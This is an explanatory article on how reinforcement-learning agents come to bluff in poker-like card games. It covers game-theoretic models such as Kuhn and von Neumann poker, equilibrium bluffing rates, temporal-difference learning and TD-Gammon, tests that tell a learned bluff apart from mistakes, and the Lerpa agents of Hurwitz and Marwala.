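# How Reinforcement-Learning Agents Learn to Bluff and Anticipate Opponents in Card Games

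## Hidden-information card games and learning by self-play

A reinforcement-learning agent is a computer program that improves at a task by trial and error, guided only by a numerical reward. Researchers have trained such agents on poker and other card games by having them play very large numbers of hands against copies of themselves or against other learners. Without being programmed to bluff, some of these agents bet or stay in with a weak hand and so make opponents with stronger hands fold. In an early report, *Multi-Agent Modeling Using Intelligent Agents in the Game of Lerpa*, Hurwitz and Marwala (2007) wrote that their agents learned to anticipate each other's reactions and to "bluff" accordingly. Judging such a claim requires some knowledge of how the agents learn and of game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide.

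Six games recur in this research:

- Kuhn poker, which the mathematician Harold Kuhn devised in 1950, has a three-card deck, two players with one card each, and a single bet of one chip.
- Leduc hold'em is a slightly larger toy poker with six cards and two rounds of betting.
- Texas hold'em, the most popular form of poker, has a 52-card deck, two private cards for each player, shared cards on the table and four rounds of betting.
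- Lerpa is a trick-taking gambling game in which each player looks at their cards and then decides whether to stay in or drop out.
- Dou Dizhu is a Chinese game for three, in which one player races two partners to get rid of all their cards.
- Liar's dice replaces the cards with dice that each player rolls in secret; players take turns raising a claim about how many dice show a certain face, until one of them calls the other a liar.

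The games differ enormously in size. Kuhn solved his poker game by hand. Two-player Texas hold'em has about 10¹³ decision points when the bet sizes are fixed and 10¹⁶¹ when players choose them freely, according to *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017).

### What hidden cards change

Chess and Go are games of perfect information, in which both players see the whole position and everything that led to it. A card player has to act without knowing which of several situations is the real one. Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant (2013), in *A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker*, give an example from three-player Kuhn poker, which uses four cards numbered 1 to 4. The third player holds the 4, the first player has bet and the second has folded. The opponents could have been dealt any two of the other three cards,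 in either order, so the third player cannot tell which of six possible deals occurred.

Together the six deals form an information set, which contains all the situations a player cannot tell apart given its own cards and the actions it has seen. A policy, or strategy, gives the probability of each legal action at each information set. It may put all the probability on one action, or it may be mixed and choose among several at random. A policy must use the same probabilities for all six deals because the player cannot tell which one it faces.

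The value of an information set is therefore an average over the situations in it, weighted in Brown and Sandholm's definition by the player's belief that each situation is the true one. That belief depends on how the opponent plays as well as on the shuffle. A player with a middling card should fold to an opponent who bets only with strong cards, but may be right to call one who bets with everything, because that bet gives no information about the opponent's cards. The best response to a bet depends on what the opponent would have done with other cards, even when the actual cards and the bet are the same.

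*Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (Ganzfried, Nowak and Pinales, 2018) considers a three-player Kuhn game with a jack, queen, king and ace. In this game, whether a player should bet with the king depends on how often they also bluff with the jack. The paper gives the example of a player who bets with the ace, sometimes with the king, and never with a lower card. The others then have no reason to call without the ace, since even someone holding the king knows that the bettor must have the ace. But if only the ace calls, betting the king is a mistake, because it never gets a call from a worse card and loses an extra chip to the ace.

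A game that Brown and Sandholm call Coin Toss illustrates this with numbers. A coin lands heads or tails, and only player 1 sees it. Player 1 can sell the coin, which on average earns 50 cents after heads and costs 50 cents after tails, or play on and let player 2 guess the side. Player 1 loses a dollar if the guess is right and wins a dollar if it is wrong. If player 2 always guesses heads, player 1 sells after heads, plays on after tails and averages 75 cents. If player 2 always guesses tails, player 1 does the reverse and averages 25 cents. Player 2 does best by guessing heads a quarter of the time and tails three-quarters of the time, which holds player 1's average to zero.

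If the selling prices are swapped so that tails sells at a profit, player 2 should now guess heads three-quarters of the time, even though the payoffs in the guessing stage are the same. The best strategy changes because of what player 1 could have earned by selling instead. A poker player facing a bet is in a similar position, because the bettor could have checked or folded, and the value of those options with each hand affects which hands the bettor is likely to bet.

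Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, describe a card game with an imaginary referee. Each of two players has one of 52 cards, but only the referee can see them. On each turn, a player announces the probability of folding, calling and raising with every card it might hold, which makes 156 numbers, and the referee picks an action using the probabilities for the player's actual card. If the players know each other's policies, this game is strategically identical to the ordinary one, in which players see their own cards. A decision in a card game is therefore a plan for every hand the player might have, and the plan for weak hands affects how much the player wins with strong ones.

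### Best response, equilibrium and exploitability

Rock-paper-scissors also hides information, because neither player sees the other's choice before making their own. A win scores 1 point and a loss scores −1. If an opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, paper wins half the games and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25 points per game. Rock breaks even and scissors loses 0.25. Always playing paper is therefore the best response, which is the policy that earns the most against a fixed set of opponents' policies. An opponent who notices can easily beat it by switching to scissors, but rock beats scissors, and the players can keep switching in this way forever.

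A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only its own. In rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each option with probability one third, and neither has a reason to keep adapting to the other. A policy's exploitability measures how far it is from this standard, as the average amount a worst-case opponent can win against it, with the players taking each seat half the time if the seats differ. The equal mix has an exploitability of zero, and the rock-heavy policy above has 0.25. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* that any policy that always makes the same choice scores 1, the worst possible.

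In a game with hidden information, the value of an action can depend on how often the player takes it. A bluff that makes money when it is rare can lose money when it is frequent. Brown and colleagues change rock-paper-scissors so that a win or loss counts double whenever either player chose scissors. The equilibrium is then 40% rock, 40% paper and 20% scissors. At those frequencies each choice earns exactly zero on average, so a player who knew only these values could not work out how often to make each choice. If the player always chose rock, the opponent could switch to paper and win.

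In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player wins what the other loses, an equilibrium policy limits how much a player can lose on average to any opponent. At equilibrium the opponent is already playing a best response, so no other policy could take more from the equilibrium player. Some games favour one seat, but a player who follows an equilibrium policy and takes both seats equally often cannot lose on average to anyone. Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, calls this guarantee arguably the most appealing property of such policies, since it lets researchers work towards one target without knowing which opponents the program will face.

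The drawback of this protection is that the equal mix only breaks even against someone who always plays rock, while paper would win every game. The drawback is smaller in poker, where an opponent can make outright mistakes. Brown and Sandholm (2019) explain in their paper on the poker program Pluribus that an equilibrium policy can profit from these mistakes without having to detect them.

### Why a third player removes the guarantee

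In a three-player zero-sum game, one player's loss is not necessarily a particular opponent's gain. For three-player Kuhn poker, Szafron and colleagues found a family of equilibria in which the first player's policy is always the same, while the second player can vary how often it bluffs by betting with its two weakest cards, from never to a quarter of the time. If the second player never makes these bets, the first player loses an average of 1/48 of a chip per hand. At the maximum rate, the first player's loss grows by half, to 1/32, and it has no better policy to switch to. The second player's own result stays the same, and the third player gains the difference.

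Another problem is which equilibrium to play. In the Lemonade Stand Game, which Brown and Sandholm use as their example, each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each player picks a point from a different equilibrium, they will probably end up badly spaced. Szafron and colleagues found the same problem in three-player Kuhn poker, where the second player loses an extra 1/96 of a chip per hand in one mismatched combination. This cannot happen in two-player zero-sum games, because policies from different equilibria always form an equilibrium together.

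Agents can still win games with more than two players without the guarantee that equilibrium play has in two-player games. Ganzfried and colleagues entered an exact equilibrium policy for three-player Kuhn poker against ten programs from a class project, some of which used neural networks or modelled their opponents. It came first, with a total about a tenth higher than the runner-up's. This is modest evidence, since it comes from one tiny game and a field of student programs. Pluribus provides much stronger evidence. It beat elite professionals at six-player Texas hold'em using methods with no known guarantee for more than two players, and Brown and Sandholm said their goal was to beat people consistently, not to reach any particular equilibrium. In Dou Dizhu, or Lerpa with a full table, low exploitability does not mean what it does in two-player poker, so results against particular opponents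 matter more.

### Learning from reward

An agent can look for a good policy without anyone solving the game first. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes reinforcement learning as a process in which the agent observes a situation, acts, and receives a number that reflects how well it did. No teacher supplies the right move. In a card game, the number is usually the chips won or lost. It often arrives only at the end of the hand, so the agent has to work out which earlier decisions helped or hurt the result.

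Many agents do this by estimating values with a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable weights. The network takes a numerical encoding of what the player can see, such as its own cards and the bets so far, and outputs an estimate of the expected result. Training adjusts the weights to bring these estimates closer to what happens in play. Because similar inputs tend to produce similar outputs, the network can also give a reasonable estimate for a hand it has never seen, which is essential in a game with more situations than any program could encounter. The simplest way to use the estimates is to play greedily, which means taking the action with the highest estimate.

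Temporal-difference (TD) learning adjusts an earlier prediction of the result towards a later one, without waiting for the final result. Suppose a network predicts a win of two chips just after the deal, then a loss of one chip after an opponent raises. The later prediction uses more information, so training lowers the earlier one towards it. At the end of the hand, the actual result replaces the later prediction. Over many hands, the effect of wins and losses spreads back to the first decisions. In a version called TD(λ), each correction also applies to predictions further back in the hand, with a weight that shrinks by a factor of λ for each step back.

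In self-play, the opponents are copies of the agent, its past versions or fellow learners. Pluribus began by playing at random and gradually found which actions, and which probabilities over those actions, did better against earlier versions of its own strategy. It used no records of human play. Self-play is attractive because the opponents improve along with the learner, but their constant changes also make learning harder. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) note in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* that the environment seems to keep changing from each agent's point of view, so an estimate that was right early in training may be wrong later.

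### TD-Gammon

Arthur Samuel's checkers program used a form of self-play in 1959. Pollack and Blair (1998) write in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy* that researchers later largely gave up on the method, partly because programs that taught themselves tended to develop eccentric, brittle strategies that did badly against experts. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon renewed their interest in the early 1990s.

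TD-Gammon was a neural network that estimated the expected result of a backgammon position. On each turn it scored every legal move and chose the best one for the side to play, and TD(λ) then adjusted the network's weights. The weights started out random, so the early play was random too, and games could last several thousand moves, compared with the usual 50 or 60 between people. Within a few thousand games, the network had learned to hit exposed pieces, avoid leaving its own exposed and build blocking points. After 200,000 games, a version given only the raw board position matched Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games and won the 1989 Computer Olympiad.

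Stronger versions also used some hand-made descriptions of the position. In 1991 one of them lost 13 points over 51 games against leading players, about a quarter of a point per game. A later version lost a 40-game session to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by a single point. Experts changed how they played certain opening rolls after seeing the program's analysis.

Tesauro suggested chess, Go, Othello, robot control and financial trading as further uses for the method, but he did not mention card games. The method is appealing for them because backgammon is also a game of chance in which good judgement counts for more than long calculation, and a network had learned that judgement from the results of its own play. Tesauro also thought that the dice had helped, because they pushed the program into a wide variety of positions. In games without chance, a program playing itself can get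 stuck in a narrow set of situations and learn a terrible strategy that happens to work there. A shuffled deck supplies the same kind of variety as dice. Hurwitz and Marwala's Lerpa agents also used neural networks and temporal-difference learning.

Pollack and Blair trained a backgammon network without temporal-difference learning. They made small random changes to the weights and moved the network slightly towards any altered version that beat it. The final network won 40% of its games against a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences. They concluded that much of TD-Gammon's success came from self-play and from backgammon itself, where a lucky roll can reverse the game until near its end. The experiment suggests that backgammon is unusually easy to learn through self-play, but it does not show that the learning method was unimportant, because their network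 was far weaker than TD-Gammon.

In backgammon, both players also see the whole board, which is the more serious difference from card games. Heinrich and Silver (2016) write in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* that TD-Gammon's algorithm is sound for two-player zero-sum games with perfect information but does not generally converge when information is hidden.

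## What counts as a bluff

Hidden cards make bluffing possible. A bluff is a bet, or a decision to stay in, with a hand that is unlikely to win if an opponent contests it. It makes money because opponents fold better hands.

Other definitions differ mainly in how they treat the player's state of mind. Hurwitz and Marwala define a bluff as an action that misrepresents the player's cards and is intended to make opponents fold. Kuhn, in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, used the word for any bet with the lowest of the game's three cards. Ferguson and Ferguson, in *On the Borel and von Neumann Poker Models*, call a bet a bluff if the player knows it will lose if called by an opponent who plays optimally. Researchers can check cards, folds and winnings in the record of a game, but establishing what a neural network intends is much harder. Whether a bet wins money doesn't depend on an intention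 to mislead, though that intention may matter to whether a bluff is deception.

### Psychology or odds

Hurwitz and Marwala treat bluffing as a statistical decision, as sensible as any other strategy, and call this view "playing the odds". They contrast it with the view that bluffing is purely psychological. Anyone who holds that view, they write, would have to conclude that their Lerpa agents had developed psyches of their own.

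Kuhn wrote in 1950, early in the mathematical study of poker, that people generally thought the game's psychological aspects, such as bluffing, put it beyond the reach of mathematics. Play between people gives this view some support. Ferguson and Ferguson point out in *The Endgame in Poker* that players give away information through mannerisms, hesitation and nervousness. Poker players call these signs "tells", and a player who does not know they have a tell cannot allow for it.

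John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, also talked about bluffing in terms of what people think. According to the writer Jacob Bronowski, von Neumann said during a wartime taxi ride that "real life consists of bluffing, of little tactics of deception". Today in Science History's *Bluff Quotes* cautions that this is probably Bronowski's recollection, not von Neumann's exact words. However, von Neumann's own model of poker doesn't include players' facial expressions or personalities.

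John von Neumann published a simplified model of poker with the economist Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. Two players each put one chip into the pot and receive a random number between 0 and 1 as a hand. The first player can check, in which case the higher number wins the pot, or bet a fixed amount. If the first player bets, the second can call or fold. Ferguson and Ferguson give the solution for a bet of two chips, the size of the pot. The first player should bet with any hand above 7/9 or below 1/9 and check otherwise. The second player should call with hands above 5/9. The first player then wins an average of 1/9 of a chip per hand.

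The bets with hands below 1/9 are bluffs. The first player bluffs with the worst hands because bluffing with them gives up the least. A hand of 0.4 and a hand of 0.05 both lose if the second player calls, but if the first player checks instead, the 0.4 wins fairly often and the 0.05 almost never does. The mathematician Émile Borel studied a similar game in 1938, in which a player who does not bet has to fold, so weak and middling hands are equally worthless without a bet. Ferguson and Ferguson show that the player should then bluff with the better of these hands, in case the opponent mistakenly calls with something even worse.

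Bellman and Blackwell (1949), in *Some Two-Person Games Involving Bluffing*, extended Borel's game to two sizes of bet. *On Games Involving Bluffing* (Bellman and Blackwell, 1950) explains their method more fully, beginning with a game in which a bettor and a dealer each put in one chip and receive a random number as a hand. The bettor can give up the chip or make a bet, which the dealer has to match. The best policy is to give up with hands below 1/4, bet the minimum of one chip with hands between 1/4 and 1/2, and bet the maximum with anything higher. The bet never gets larger as the hand gets worse, because a large bet cannot make the dealer fold.

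In the next version of the game, the opponent can fold. With a bet of two chips, the opponent should fold every hand below 1/2, and one of the bettor's best policies is to bet every hand above 1/4. A player with a hand of 0.3 therefore bets in both games, but for different reasons. When the dealer has to match the bet, the hand still wins three times in ten, and losing two chips most of the time is slightly better than always giving up one. When the opponent can fold, they call only with hands above 1/2, so a hand of 0.3 wins only if they fold, and only this second bet is a bluff.

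Bellman and Blackwell had expected players to need mixed strategies, and were surprised to find poker games in which both could play well without randomising. This is possible because the deal is already random. A player who bets every hand below 1/9 follows a fixed rule, but the opponent cannot see the hand and so cannot tell which bets are bluffs. An agent that always does the same thing with the same cards could therefore still bluff at a sensible rate in a game with enough different hands. However, Norman shows in *Bluffing as a mixed strategy* that von Neumann's solution no longer works if the first player can choose among many bet sizes. In Norman's solution to that game, a player bluffs at random with low hands.

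### Kuhn poker

Kuhn's game has only three cards, a jack, a queen and a king, so the deal does not provide enough randomness and the players have to randomize some of their choices. Each player puts in one chip and gets one card. The first player can check or bet one chip. After a bet, the second player calls or folds. After a check, the second player can also check, or can bet one chip, and then the first player calls or folds. If nobody folds, the player with the higher card wins one chip if there was no bet, or two chips if there was. A player who folds loses one chip.

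A player should never call with a jack, which cannot win, or fold a king, which cannot lose. Betting with a queen achieves little, because a jack will fold and a king will call. The players still have to decide how often to bet with a jack and how often to call with a queen, and the first player also has to decide how often to open by betting with a king.

In the simplest equilibrium, the first player always checks. The second player then always bets with a king, always checks with a queen, and bets with probability x when holding a jack. If the first player has a queen and faces a bet, they call with probability y.

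The value of x comes from the first player's decision with a queen. Before the bet, the second player is equally likely to hold a king or a jack, so there are x jack bets for every king bet. Folding loses one chip. Calling wins two chips against a jack and loses two against a king, for an average of (2x − 2)/(1 + x). This equals −1, the same as folding, when x = 1/3. The first player should always fold the queen if the second player bluffs less often than that, and always call if the second player bluffs more often.

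We can find y from the second player's choice with a jack. Checking always loses one chip. A bet loses two chips to a king. Against a queen, it loses two with probability y and wins one otherwise, for an average of 1 − 3y. The two cards are equally likely, so the bet averages (−2 + 1 − 3y)/2, which equals the −1 from checking when y = 1/3. The second player therefore bets with a jack one time in three after a check, and the first player calls with a queen one time in three.

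The six possible deals then have these results:

| First player's card | Second player's card | Play after the first player checks | First player's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| King | Queen | The second player checks | +1 |
| King | Jack | The second player bluffs 1/3 of the time, and the king calls | +4/3 |
| Queen | King | The second player bets, and the queen calls 1/3 of the time | −4/3 |
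| Queen | Jack | The second player bluffs 1/3 of the time, and the queen calls 1/3 of those bets | +2/3 |
| Jack | King | The second player bets, and the jack folds | −1 |
| Jack | Queen | The second player checks | −1 |

The results add up to −1/3. Each deal is equally likely, so the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand. Kuhn thought this disadvantage plausibly came from having to act first.

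Bluffing with a jack helps the second player win more with a king. The jack itself loses an average of one chip whether the second player bets or checks. If the second player never bluffed, the first player could fold every queen to a bet, and the game would be even. Because the second player sometimes bluffs, the first player calls with some queens, and the second player wins an extra chip whenever one of those calls is against a king. This happens in a third of the hands where the first player has a queen and the second has a king, and it accounts for the whole profit of 1/18.

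The first player has other equilibrium policies that include opening bets. Kuhn found that if the first player bets the king with probability γ, for any γ from 0 to 1, the player must bet the jack with probability γ/3 and, after checking the queen, call a bet with probability γ/3 + 1/3. The first player never opens with a bet when γ is 0, but when γ is 1 the player bets every king and a third of jacks, and calls with two-thirds of queens. The second player's only equilibrium policy is to bluff with a third of jacks after a check and call with a third of queens after a bet. The first player loses 1/18 on average with each of these policies.

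Kuhn also changed the size of the bet relative to the ante, the chip that each player puts in at the start. As the bet grows from one ante towards two, the second player's bluffing rate with the jack rises from a third towards a half. When the bet reaches two antes, the game has an equilibrium with no bluffing, and neither player has an advantage. A bluff of that size risks as much as it can win, so it would have to succeed more than half the time to make a profit, which is impossible because the opponent has the king half the time.

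The players and cards are the same in each version, so the change in bluffing comes entirely from the stakes. *The emergence of bluff in poker-like games* (2009) reaches a similar conclusion with an even simpler game, in which two players decide at the same time whether to fold or call. Because bluffing appears there too, the paper suggests that it is perfectly rational.

These results show that bluffing does not depend on psychology, though psychology may still be useful to a bluffer. The most profitable bluffing rate against a particular person depends on how often that person folds, which nerves, pride or a bad evening can affect. A learning agent can learn how often its opponents fold without knowing why.

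### How often to bluff

The same reasoning gives a rule for bets of any size. Suppose the pot contains P chips and a player bets s chips with a hand that cannot win a showdown. The player wins P if the opponent folds and loses s if the opponent calls. If f is the fraction of the time that the opponent folds, the bluff breaks even when

fP = (1 − f)s, which gives f = s/(P + s).

The opponent has a similar calculation to make. A call with a hand that beats only bluffs wins P + s against a bluff and loses s against a strong hand. If q is the fraction of bets that are bluffs, the call breaks even when

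q(P + s) = (1 − q)s, which gives q = s/(P + 2s).

In Kuhn poker the pot is two chips and the bet is one, so f should be 1/3 and q should be 1/4. The solution matches both values. When the second player bluffs with a jack, the first player has a queen half the time and folds it two times in three, so the bluff succeeds 1/3 of the time. The second player bets with every king and a third of jacks, so one bet in four is a bluff. The same fraction of the first player's opening bets are bluffs, whatever the value of γ, because the first player bets a jack a third as often as a king.

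The bluffing rate, which is how often a player bets a given weak hand, differs from the share of bets that are bluffs. In Kuhn poker, the second player's bluffing rate with a jack is 1/3, while the share of bluffs is 1/4. Larger bets allow a larger share of bluffs because the caller must risk more relative to what they can win. With a bet the size of the pot, an opponent has to fold half the time for a bluff to break even, and a third of the bets can be bluffs. With a bet of twice the pot, these figures rise to 2/3 and 2/5.

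The right bluffing rate also depends on how often the player has a strong hand. Ferguson and Ferguson analyse a final round of betting in which one player has either a certain winner or a certain loser, and both players know the probability of each. *Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker* gives the example of a player who has the winning hand a quarter of the time and can bet the size of the pot. That player should bluff with a sixth of the losing hands, and the opponent should call half the time. In 24 hands, the player would typically bet six winners and three losers. If the player has a winner more than two-thirds of the time, bluffs are too rare for calling to be worthwhile, so the player should bet every hand and the opponent should always fold.

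Another round of betting makes early bluffs much more common. If the same player can bet the size of the pot twice, Ferguson and Ferguson's formulas give a bluffing rate of 5/12 in the first round. After a call, the player should continue with only 2/5 of those bluffs. The rate of bluffing in both rounds is therefore 1/6, the same as the bluffing rate in the game with one round. So a player who often bluffs in the first round and gives up after a call may be playing correctly.

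The formula for folds assumes that the bluffer would win nothing by checking. In von Neumann's game with a pot-sized bet, the second player folds 5/9 of the time, slightly more than the half that the formula gives. A first player with a hand of 1/9 would win the pot one time in nine by checking, so a bluff has to earn at least that much. The share of bluffs matches the formula exactly. The first player bets with the lowest ninth of hands and the highest two-ninths, so one-third of the bets are bluffs.

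### Plays that resemble bluffs

A semi-bluff is a bet with a hand that is probably behind but could improve when more cards appear. In six-card Leduc hold'em, a player holding a jack in the first round has a one-in-five chance that the shared card will be the other jack and make a winning pair. A semi-bluff can make money when opponents fold or when the hand improves, so it needs fewer folds than a pure bluff. If a hand wins one time in five after a call, and there is no more betting, a pot-sized bet breaks even when opponents fold 2/7 of the time, compared with half the time for a pure bluff. Many early bets in poker are semi-bluffs, and an agent may learn to make them partly because opponents fold and partly because the hand can improve.

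Slow-playing is checking or calling with a strong hand to hide its strength. Kuhn called it "underbidding" when a player checked with the king. In his family of policies for the first player, all but the two extremes include both underbidding and bluffing. Both tactics can mislead an opponent about a player's cards, but slow-playing keeps opponents with weaker hands in the pot, while bluffing makes opponents with stronger hands fold.

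A player may also bet a weak hand by mistake. Early in training, a neural network's estimates are poor, and it may rate a bad hand as a good one. If an opponent folds, the bet looks like a successful bluff, but the agent would make the same bet against opponents who never folded. Betting a weak hand can also be correct for reasons unrelated to folding, as with the hand of 0.3 against a dealer who had to match every bet.

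Learning agents also bet weak hands because they explore at random, which people mostly don't do. An agent with an ε-greedy policy usually picks the action it rates highest, but with a small probability ε it picks an action at random, so that it keeps trying actions it currently rates as bad. With ε at 5% and two legal actions, it will bet about 2.5% of its worst hands even if it has learned that betting them loses money. Over 100,000 such hands, it will make about 2,500 bets that look like bluffs but don't reflect anything it has learned about bluffing.

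A bluff also differs from a spoken lie, because a bet puts chips at risk but doesn't state anything that could be false. The player makes the same bet with strong hands, so an opponent who understands the game will treat it as a sign of strength only as far as the player's policy justifies. Bluffing in liar's dice is closer to lying because a player's claim may be false, although the rules treat the claim as a bid and everyone expects some claims to be untrue.

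### Four tests for a learned bluff

*Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker* (Začiragić, Plaat and Batenburg, 2025) formally defines bluffing for trained agents. An action is a bluff if the player's hand is weaker than the average hand an observer would expect after seeing the action, and if the action has a higher expected value than checking or calling. The first condition means that the action makes the hand look stronger than it is, and the second means that the player has a reason to take it.

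The definition is too broad because it includes actions that are profitable for any reason. Suppose the first player in von Neumann's game never bluffs and bets only with hands above 7/9, while the opponent still calls with anything above 5/9. Half of the betting hands are weaker than the average betting hand, and betting them earns more than checking because worse hands call. These bets meet both conditions, but none of them is a bluff. Začiragić and colleagues also use a simpler rule for their 52-card version of Leduc hold'em, counting any raise with a card below a ten and no pair as an attempted bluff. This is a reasonable way to find weak hands, but it would also count semi-bluffs and mistakes as bluffs.

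Four tests together separate a learned bluff from the plays that resemble it:

1. The hand is weak if an opponent contests it.
2. The action makes opponents fold more often than the alternative would.
3. The agent's preference for the action depends on those folds.
4. The behaviour persists after learning and exploration stop.

A hand that beats most random hands may still be weak against the hands with which opponents call a large bet. In Kuhn poker, a jack always loses after a call, but in larger games a researcher needs to estimate a hand's chance of winning from many deals in which opponents stayed in. Betting a weak hand that has a good chance of improving is better described as a semi-bluff.

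A researcher can check whether an action causes folds by replaying the same deals with the alternative action and comparing the opponents' responses. A single fold after a weak bet is poor evidence, because the opponent may have been about to fold anyway. It also matters which hands fold, because once all the cards are dealt, a player gains nothing by making a hand fold that would have lost at showdown.

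Showing that a bet depends on folds is the hardest part of identifying a bluff, and it rules out the possibility that the agent misjudged its hand. In Kuhn poker, simple arithmetic is enough to show this. If the first player never folded, the second player would lose two chips by betting a jack and only one by checking, so the bet makes sense only because the first player sometimes folds. A neural network would keep betting if its opponents were made to call only during a test, because its estimates would still reflect the folds in its training. A better experiment is to retrain the agent against opponents that cannot fold and see whether it stops betting weak hands. At equilibrium, bluffing and checking may be equally good for the agent, in which case the test is whether bluffing becomes worse than checking when opponents cannot fold.

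For the last test, a researcher fixes the network's weights, turns off random exploration and lets the agent play many more hands. This removes accidental bets and behaviour that appears only temporarily during training. Some learners swing between bluffing constantly and never bluffing, so the result from a single saved copy may depend on when the researcher saved it. Testing copies from several points in training gives a better picture.

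An agent can pass all four tests and still bluff badly. Suppose the first player in Kuhn poker always checks, then folds every queen if the second player bets. The second player does best by bluffing with every jack, which reduces the average loss with that card from one chip to half a chip. These are real bluffs, but they are three times as frequent as in equilibrium. If the first player starts calling with every queen, the second player goes from winning an average of 1/6 of a chip per hand to losing the same amount.

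## How a temporal-difference learner values a hand

A program that learns by estimating values chooses the action with the highest estimated value. It does not look for chances to bluff, and it stays in with a weak hand only if it rates that above folding. Hurwitz and Marwala built agents of this kind for Lerpa at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg between 2005 and 2007. Their design is simple enough to trace from the cards to the decision.

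### The rules of Lerpa

Lerpa uses an ordinary deck without the eights, nines and tens, which leaves 40 cards. The ace ranks highest in each suit, followed by the seven and then the king. Each player gets three cards, and Hurwitz and Marwala's version has four players. The dealer turns a card face up, and its suit becomes trumps, which beat cards of every other suit. Dealers may turn up their own last card before looking at it, but then they must play the hand.

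Starting to the dealer's left, each player chooses whether to play or fold, and everyone can see the earlier choices. Those who stay in then play three tricks. One player leads a card, and the others must play the same suit if they can. A player who has none of that suit may play a trump. The highest trump wins the trick, or the highest card of the suit led if no one played a trump, and the winner leads the next trick. Anyone holding the ace of trumps must play it as soon as the rules allow.

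The dealer puts three chips into the pot, and each trick earns a third of it. A player who stays in and wins no tricks must match the pot for the next hand. In the simulation this penalty was always three chips, and the extra chips did not carry over. Folding costs nothing. A player who can win at most one trick therefore has to win it three times out of four to break even.

### The TD(λ) update

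The agents learned with TD(λ), the same method as TD-Gammon. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, gave its exact form. After each new prediction, the rule changes the network's weights by

Δw = α(Pₜ₊₁ − Pₜ) Σ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇Pₖ,

where the sum covers every prediction so far, from k = 1 to k = t. The terms have these meanings:

- Δw is the change in the weights.
- Pₜ is a prediction and Pₜ₊₁ is the next one. Their difference is the error that drives learning. After the last decision, the actual result takes the place of Pₜ₊₁.
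- α is the learning rate, a small number that limits each change.
- ∇Pₖ is the gradient of prediction k, which gives the effect on that prediction of a slight increase in each weight.
- λᵗ⁻ᵏ gives the latest prediction a weight of 1, the one before it λ, the one before that λ², and so on.

The program keeps a running total of the gradients for each weight. At every step, it multiplies the total by λ and adds the newest gradient, so it does not need to store the old predictions.

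A Lerpa player makes up to three decisions in a hand: whether to play, which card to play first and which card to play second. The third card involves no choice. Suppose an agent stays in and estimates its chance of winning no tricks after each decision, and then does win none:

| Point in the hand | Estimated chance of winning no tricks | Change at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| After staying in | 0.40 | −0.10 |
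| After the first card | 0.30 | +0.40 |
| After the second card | 0.70 | +0.30 |
| End of the hand | 1 | |

With λ = 1, all three changes apply in full to the first estimate, and they add up to 0.60, the difference between that estimate and the result. With λ = 0.1, the first estimate changes by −0.10 + 0.04 + 0.003, or about −0.06, before α scales it down. The agent becomes slightly more optimistic about staying in, even though it lost three chips, because the first card seemed to go well. The same hand raises the second estimate by 0.43, and when a similar hand reaches that point again, the update to the first estimate will use this higher value.

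Sutton gives a good reason to learn from a guess instead of the result. Suppose a player enters an unfamiliar position, moves from it to one that loses 90% of the time, and then gets lucky and wins. Someone who learned only from the result would rate the unfamiliar position as winning, while a temporal-difference learner would rate it as bad, which is more likely to be right.

Temporal-difference learning undervalues an unfamiliar position if it leads to a familiar one that usually loses but always wins when reached that way. This can easily happen in a card game if the network's inputs leave out something important, such as who has folded, because two different situations can then have the same inputs.

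Sutton tested several values of λ on a simple random walk. When the learner saw each sequence once, a λ of about 0.3 worked best and 1 worked worst. Hurwitz and Marwala chose their settings by playing four agents with different values against each other, and the winner had α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and an exploration rate of 0.01. They were surprised that low values of α and λ did best, and suggested that higher ones made an agent overreact to bad luck. A low λ is also less of a disadvantage in Lerpa than in a long game, since the result has to travel back through only three predictions.

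Sutton proved that the simplest version of the method, with λ = 0 and predictions that are weighted sums of the inputs, converges on average to the right values. His proof assumes that the process that produces the sequences does not change. It does not cover the Lerpa agents, because they used a network with a hidden layer and their opponents were also learning.

### From cards to a predicted return

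The network receives its inputs as bits. Each of the agent's own cards takes seven, four for its rank and three for its suit. The suit bits record whether the card is a trump, belongs to another suit in which the agent has several cards, or is the highest, second-highest or third-highest of the agent's single cards, meaning those that are the only one of their suit in the hand. Because these bits don't distinguish hearts from clubs, anything the network learns about a lone king of clubs also applies to a lone king of hearts.

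In his master's dissertation, *Multi-Agent modelling using Intelligent Agents in Competative Games*, Hurwitz (2006) calculated that this reduces the number of possible inputs for the hand and trump suit from 256,000 to 6,420. The second figure counts some hands more than once, in different orders. Without these repeats, there are 2,360 different hands.

When the agent chooses a card to play, the network also receives up to eight cards that players have already put on the table, each encoded in six bits. These bits show how a card compares with the agent's own cards in that suit, which matters more than its exact rank. The ace of trumps has its own code because of its special rule.

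Other inputs show separately for each player whether they are in, have folded or have yet to choose, so the network can learn that staying in means more from one opponent than from another. The network receives no record of earlier hands, so anything it has learned about the opponents is in its weights.

Hurwitz and Marwala (2007), in *Learning to Bluff*, call the design of the agent's "view" of the game the most important part of creating agents that bluff. This is plausible because a network without inputs showing who has folded cannot connect folds with results. However, they do not compare their agents with one that lacked these inputs. They also tried to measure how strongly each input affected the agents' decisions, but report that their encoding of the cards made this analysis fail.

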